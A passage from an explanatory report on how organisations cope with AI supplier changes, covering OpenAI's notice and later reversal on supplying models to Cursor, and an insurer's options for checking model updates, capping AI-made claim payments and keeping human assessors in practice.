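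Accounts of the suspension describe what Anthropic told its customers to do, but not what those customers did or what they lost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. A British minister said that the suspension had affected customers in the UK and used it to argue for technological independence.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

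Cursor is a coding program that lets users choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models until the shutoff but get no new ones.

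OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice that it would stop supplying models, the longest notice their contract provided for. The companies whose programmers used Cursor weren't parties to that contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that EU rules on switching between cloud services help customers who want to leave a provider, but not when the provider stops serving them. Nobody has yet ruled on whether those rules cover access to AI models.

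Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes several fallbacks for Cursor users. They could buy access from OpenAI directly and connect it to Cursor, add OpenAI's own coding extension, or choose another company's model. The direct connection would have kept the same models, but it didn't work for autocomplete, background agents or automations, although it did work for chat and for agents that users ran in the editor. A team that tested only chat could have wrongly concluded that its fallback was ready.

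Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. That suggests Cursor could manage without them, but the figure is an average across users, and a team that did all its work with OpenAI's models would have had to move all of it to other models. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

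These reports include no figures on how many teams left Cursor or changed models before November. Any team that had moved everything by the deadline did so unnecessarily, and ignoring the notice happened to do no harm. A sensible team would have tested a replacement in September and October and left the switch until November. It would have lost only what it spent on the tests, and it could use the results the next time a supplier gave notice.

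### Work that can be checked or reversed

An organisation can also limit the damage a bad version can do, which requires less skill than recognising one. The insurer could let the model pay claims of up to £500 and send larger ones to a person. A short program would stop the model from paying more than the customer had claimed. Each wrong decision could then make a payment wrong by at most £500, even if nobody at the insurer understood water damage.

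The insurer would need people to decide the larger claims and would lose some of the savings that made the model attractive. A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total. If a new version wrongly paid 200 small claims a month at £300 each, every decision might look harmless, but the insurer would lose £60,000 a month.

Mistakes that are easy to reverse can also cause trouble, because somebody has to find them in time. A shop can correct a wrong product description in a minute, but the description may stay online for a year if nobody notices the error. The organisation should decide in advance who will check such work for mistakes and how often.

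### Keeping people in practice

The insurer could have its assessors decide some ordinary claims each month without the model. They would stay familiar with ordinary claims, newcomers would learn to decide them, and the insurer would keep a small team that could decide claims during an outage. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

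The assessors should record each decision before they see the model's. Every practice claim then also becomes a case for the reference set. At 50 ordinary claims a month, the insurer would have 400 after eight months, enough for the ordinary part of the 500-claim test. It would also have an up-to-date sample of the claims that nobody otherwise rechecks.

The sample would be slow to reveal a problem, though. The old version gets 2.5% of ordinary claims wrong and the new one 6.25%. Suppose the insurer investigates whenever it finds eight or more errors in three months' practice claims. It would catch the worse version about 73% of the time, but only after that version had been deciding claims for three months. If nothing had changed, it would have a false alarm about 4% of the time.

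It is also unclear how much practice is enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did many examinations without AI, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the cause was weaker attention rather than lost skill, more unaided work might not have prevented the fall. Managers may be tempted to cut the practice hours first, because the model could have decided those claims for £2 each.

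### An insurer with one experienced assessor

Suppose retirements have left the insurer with one experienced assessor. After rechecking the unusual claims and answering complaints, she has 40 hours a month to spare. Her time costs £20 an hour, and she needs ten minutes to decide a claim. Of the 800 ordinary claims each month, 60 are for more than £3,000. These figures are invented.

| Option | Her time | Other costs |
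|---|---|---|
| Decide 50 random ordinary claims a month without the model | 8 hours 20 minutes a month | None |
| Decide the 60 largest ordinary claims herself | 10 hours a month | None |
| Test a new version on 500 saved claims and read the 45 on which the versions differ | 7.5 hours per update | £1,000 in model fees |
| Test a rival's model on the same claims and read 90 differences | 15 hours | £1,000 in fees and £1,600 for a programmer |
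| Pay an outside assessor £60 an hour to read the 45 differences instead | None | £450 per update |
| Run an open-weight model | Testing it before the move | £2,500 a month and an engineer |

Doing the first two all year and testing two updates and one rival model would take her about 250 hours, roughly half her spare time. Her time, fees and programming would together cost £9,600 a year. The bad update described earlier, which caused 30 extra errors a month for three months, cost £36,000. The programme would therefore pay for itself if it prevented slightly more than one such loss every four years, without counting the larger mistakes she would also correct.

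The insurer couldn't justify its own server at this volume. It could wait a few weeks before each update without using any staff time, and probably should whenever the old version remains available. If it can choose only one option in the table, the 50 practice claims are the best choice because they supply the answers that every test there needs. If an update is due before she has built up the set, she could decide 400 old claims in 67 hours, which is less than two months of her spare time.

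The plan's main weakness is that it depends on one person. If she misjudges a type of claim, the reference set will contain the same mistake, so it would be worth paying an outsider about £500 a year to decide 50 of her claims afresh. She may also fall ill or resign during a notice period. The insurer should have her write down the reason for each answer, and could spend the £5,000 needed to train a second assessor while she is still there to teach.

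Without her, the insurer could still use her 500 answers until repair costs and policy terms had changed too much. After that, it would have to hire someone else to judge new versions, or stop letting the model pay claims where it couldn't accept a mistake.
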